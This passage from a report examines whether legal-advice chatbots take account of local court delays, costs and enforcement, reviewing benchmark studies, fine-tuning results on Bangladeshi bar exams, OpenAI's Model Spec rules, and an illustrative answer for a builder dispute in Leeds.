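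Researchers outside the United States have also questioned how well HealthBench suits other countries. *Filling in the Clinical Gaps in Benchmark* gives the example of cystic fibrosis, which is rare in Japan, so a case about it is less useful there. Advice on vaccinations before a trip needed no change. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) summarises a broader critique by Kenyan researchers, who argue that HealthBench neglects tropical diseases, reflects Western clinical assumptions and relies on expert opinion where stronger evidence exists. They proposed using clinical guidelines instead, including Kenyan and South African ones, but did not run an evaluation.

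Their last criticism also applies to courts, because court records are a better source than a panel of lawyers for how long a case takes.

### What each study measures

None of these studies reports how often answers mention delay, cost, legal aid, corruption or enforcement. Several measure accuracy, but on other topics. Only two come close to testing whether models adjust their answers to the country, and neither involves a decision about going to court.

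| Study | Mention of court conditions | Accuracy | Adjustment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Akyürek and colleagues | Possibly in some criteria, with no separate score | Of law and procedure | No, because the same dispute does not appear in several countries |
| Ganatra and colleagues | No | Of information for Indian consumers | No, because the developers set the route |
| Aftahee and colleagues | No, unless graders counted it under completeness | Of Bangladeshi law | No, because all the questions concern one country |
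| Powdthavee | No | No | Partly: of moral ratings to what a person can expect from institutions |
| Loaiza and colleagues | No | Of views on press freedom, compared with expert scores | No |
| Waight and colleagues | No | No | No, because it measures how favourable answers are to governments |
| HealthBench's global-health theme | No | Of medical advice | Partly: of medical advice to local resources |

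## What makes a model take account of local courts?

A chatbot may give the builder's customer unsuitable advice because it has no information about which country she lives in, because it has no figures for her court, or because it has the figures but doesn't adjust its advice to them. Developers can make it ask where she lives, make it state which country it has assumed, supply it with court data, or train the model on local material. The evidence for all four remedies is thin, and none solves all three problems.

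### Asking where the user lives

If the customer hasn't named a place, the chatbot can ask for one. Wang and Suresh recommend this when the answer depends heavily on a country's rules. They also warn that frequent questions make a chatbot tiresome to use, and that newcomers to a country may not know the local terms needed to answer. They did not test this approach and call for studies of whether it helps users.

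Lawyers also like the idea of a chatbot asking follow-up questions. Cheong, Xia and colleagues (2024), in *(A)I Am Not a Lawyer, But*, held seven online workshops with 20 legal experts in August 2023. Participants discussed follow-up questions at length, and several compared them to a lawyer's first call with a client. Some were concerned about privacy. Conversations with a chatbot usually lack the legal protection given to conversations with a lawyer, so a court could order the company that runs the chatbot to hand them over.

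The chatbot should therefore ask only for facts that could change its advice. In this case, it needs to know the customer's town, whether the builder has offered anything, and how soon she needs the money. The town matters because delays differ greatly between courts such as Milan and L'Aquila. While it waits for her reply, the chatbot can tell her to keep the contract and the bank record.

Telling a model where the user lives does not ensure that it applies information about the courts there. Mor-Lan and colleagues found that models still gave American answers even when the prompt named another country.

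### Stating the assumed country

When a chatbot answers for one country before the user has named it, Wang and Suresh recommend that it begin with a sentence such as "I'm assuming you live in the United States." Otherwise, they suggest briefly comparing several countries. Stating the assumption is especially important if a developer tells the chatbot to give a single direct answer, because that instruction sharply increased answers for the United States in their study.

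This remedy takes almost no effort from the user. A customer in Bologna can see at once that the answer is for someone else, but she still has no advice for Bologna. Wang and Suresh have not tested whether people notice such statements or act on them.

A correct statement such as "This answer applies to Italy" can also give false reassurance if the advice that follows leaves out delay, cost and enforcement. The chatbot would be more useful if it also stated its assumptions about the court, for example that a claim takes about a year and that most winners get paid. The customer could then check these locally.

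### Supplying court data

The customer can type in her court's figures, as in the stated-conditions prompt, but few people know them. A developer can instead put them in the chatbot's hidden instructions, or the chatbot can search for them.

*Do Small Models Use the Law You Give Them?* (Mahadi, Alam and colleagues, 2026), a study from Bangladesh, tested whether small models use the law in their prompts. It used three versions of the Chinese model Qwen3.5, with 0.8, 2 and 4 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The models answered the Bangladesh Bar Council's multiple-choice exams for 2022 and 2023, which had 100 questions each, in Bangla and in a machine translation into English.

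The models answered questions both with no law in the prompt and with up to five legal provisions from each of two search methods, one based on matching words and the other on similar meaning. Each model answered every question three times under each condition, and a question counted as correct only if all three answers were right.

Supplying the models with law barely changed the average scores of the two smaller ones (−1.0 points for the smallest and +0.8 for the middle one), but it raised the largest model's average by 6.6 points. In one question, the search found the right provision, an exception for spouses in the Penal Code. The smallest model repeated the provision but still chose "siblings" in two of its three answers.

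Larger models probably do better. GPT OSS 120B, an OpenAI model with about 120 billion parameters, scored 13 points higher in English and about 4 points higher in Bangla when given the law. Those figures come from a single run, so they are only a rough guide.

Using a supplied fact about delay or cost is a different task from applying a supplied legal provision. The right provision usually determines the answer to an exam question, but to decide whether to sue, a model has to weigh a six-year wait against the cost, the share that winners collect, the builder's offer and how soon the customer needs the money. A model could therefore use supplied law well enough to pass the bar exam and still tell her to sue in the slow court.

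Facts about local courts may also be harder to find than the relevant law. A message about a builder and a deposit resembles a provision on breach of contract much more than a table of pending cases, so the chatbot would have to search for court statistics deliberately. Ceron and colleagues found that even with search, chatbots do not reliably answer for the right country.

Court figures can go out of date quickly. For example, Istat's estimate of how long an Italian case takes to go through all three levels of court fell by almost two years between 2019 and 2025. At a discount rate of 10% a year, a euro received after the 2019 wait is worth 52 cents today, and one received after the 2025 wait is worth 63 cents. A chatbot using the 2019 figure would undervalue suing, and the customer could notice the problem only if the answer gave the figure's date.

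### Training on local material

Mahadi and colleagues also trained their three models on 2,165 questions and answers in Bangla and English, with about a tenth held back for checking. The questions and answers, partly written by language models, covered six Bangladeshi acts and three schedules. The training method, LoRA, adjusts a small set of added parameters, here about 1% of the total. Every example included the relevant provision in the format the search would later use, so the models were trained to answer from supplied text.

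The table gives average scores out of 100, calculated from the published results for both years and languages.

| Model size | Before training, no law supplied | Before training, law supplied | After training, no law supplied | After training, law supplied |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 billion | 2.5 | 1.5 | 10.5 | 18.6 |
| 2 billion | 9.5 | 10.3 | 12.8 | 20.4 |
| 4 billion | 22.5 | 29.1 | 18.0 | 28.3 |

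Training clearly helped the two smaller models, which also began to benefit from supplied law. Training had no significant overall effect on the largest model. Its gain from supplied law looks larger after training only because the model did worse without that law. Its English scores fell, possibly because the researchers reused settings they had chosen for the smallest model.

The scoring makes the improvement look larger than it would to someone who asks each question once. On the 2022 English exam, with provisions chosen by meaning, the smallest model's score rose from 2 to 34. When two right answers out of three were enough, it rose from 32 to 53. Across individual answers, accuracy improved by about 7 points for the smallest model and 6 for the middle one. Some of that gain came from clearer formatting. Before training, the scoring software could not read 8 to 26% of these two models'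 answers and marked them wrong.

Training had its largest effect on the language the models replied in. Before training, 44 to 53% of the models' readable replies to Bangla questions were mostly in English, so a customer who reads only Bangla couldn't have used them. After training, the share was below 1% for every model.

Other errors were about the law itself. In early trials with no law supplied, the untrained models repeatedly cited India's criminal procedure code of 1973 instead of Bangladesh's code of 1898. A model can therefore wrongly default to a neighbouring country as well as to the United States. Even after training, the middle model cited a subsection that does not exist.

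The training material also leaves out most of what the builder's customer needs. Mahadi and colleagues mention Bangladesh's court backlog and narrow eligibility for legal aid, but built their training questions from statutes. These include the Limitation Act, so the training could help with filing deadlines, but it would not teach a model how long a case takes in practice.

To teach a model to take account of local courts, developers would need different examples, such as the builder dispute with slow and quick court figures and the route local lawyers would choose in each case. The examples for every country should include both slow and quick courts. If every Bangladeshi example ended with a settlement, the model might learn to discourage everyone in Bangladesh from suing. Facts learned in training also stay fixed until the developer retrains the model, so it seems better to train a model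 to use court figures and supply current ones in the prompt.

### Information or advice?

Even if a model can use court figures, rules may prevent it from recommending a route. In the workshops, each expert chose two to four realistic legal questions from a set of 20 and picked a suitable type of response from seven options, which ranged from a content warning to recommending specific actions. Most experts preferred responses that gave information, few chose recommending actions, and nobody chose the content warning.

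The experts wanted a chatbot to consider where users live and what they can afford. But some also said that it should not recommend actions, predict who will win or weigh costs against benefits. The earlier formula for the value of suing involves both prediction and weighing costs against benefits. Under these restrictions, a chatbot could mention court conditions but not adjust its advice to them. For example, it could tell the customer that a case takes six years but not that she should therefore settle.

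These objections deserve limited weight. Cheong and colleagues attribute each to between two and four participants and report little consensus on how chatbots should respond. All but two of the experts were based in the United States, no clients took part, and the workshops took place more than three years before October 2026. Experts who used AI more were more open to tailored answers.

OpenAI, which helped fund the workshops through a grant programme, takes a similar approach in the Model Spec, its public document on how its models should behave. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) tells models to consider which actions are "sensitive to assumptions about the user's intent and goals" and to ask clarifying questions where appropriate. It also recommends giving users "the information they need to make their own informed decisions". Neither passage mentions courts, but the customer clearly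 needs to know about a six-year wait.

*On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that an earlier version of the Model Spec included the rule "Provide information without giving regulated advice" and lists it at "developer level". In the October 2025 version, companies that build chatbots on OpenAI's models can override rules at that level, but ordinary users cannot. If the rule still has that status, a legal charity could build a chatbot that recommends a route. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's behavior on medical and legal topics stays the same* reports that OpenAI's separate usage policies also warn about advice that "requires a license".

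OpenAI has since updated the Model Spec. According to its *Model Release Notes* (2026), the August 2026 update clarified how models should handle unsupported premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". A chatbot that followed the updated spec would presumably tell the customer if it had no figure for her court. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the rules, so a tester still has to check the answers.

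A chatbot that avoids giving advice will often tell the customer to consult a local lawyer, even where she can't find or afford one. If it says this instead of giving her court figures, she may get no local information. Naming a free or cheap legal service and suggesting what to ask there would help her more.

Court staff can supply only part of what is missing. Cheong and colleagues reproduce guidance that allows Texas court staff to explain how to file a small claim and what to do if someone cannot afford the fee. Staff are not allowed to say whether a small claim would be better than an ordinary civil case, and the customer's question about whether to sue at all requires the same kind of judgment.

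### An improved answer to the builder dispute

Suppose the customer mentions that her bathroom is in Leeds and that the builder has offered her nothing. The answer below is an illustration, not the output of a real model, but it uses the actual delay figure for England and Wales.

| Part | Illustrative answer |
| --- | --- |
| Assumed country | You mentioned Leeds, so I'm assuming the courts of England and Wales apply. If that's wrong, tell me before you act on this. |
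| Recommended route | Write to the builder and give him 14 days to return the deposit. If he doesn't, file a small claim, provided the deposit is within the limit. |
| Delay | The Ministry of Justice's median wait was 41 weeks for small claims that reached trial in April to June 2026. This is a national figure, so check the one for your local court. If he ignores the claim, you may win without a trial. |
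| Cost | You pay one fee to start and another if the case goes to trial. Check the current fees for your amount. If you win, you can usually recover them, but not a lawyer's bill. |
| Enforcement | Winning doesn't guarantee payment. It helps that he is still in business and owns a van, but I don't have a reliable figure for how many winners collect. |
| Deadline | If you wait too long, you could lose your claim. Tell me the start date he agreed to, and I'll help you find the deadline. Don't let negotiations run past it. |
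| Alternatives | If he offers part of the money now, compare it with what you could expect after the wait and the fees. You could also complain to his trade association, if he has one. Citizens Advice may be able to help you. |

The answer does not give a date for the deadline because the customer has not said when the builder should have started. A tester could replace the figures for delay, cost and enforcement with those for the invented slow court. The recommendation should then change to a complaint or a negotiated settlement, with filing mainly to meet the deadline.

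The answer is also long for someone reading on a phone. The chatbot could first show only the country, the route, the deadline and any court figure that changed the route, and let her open the rest.
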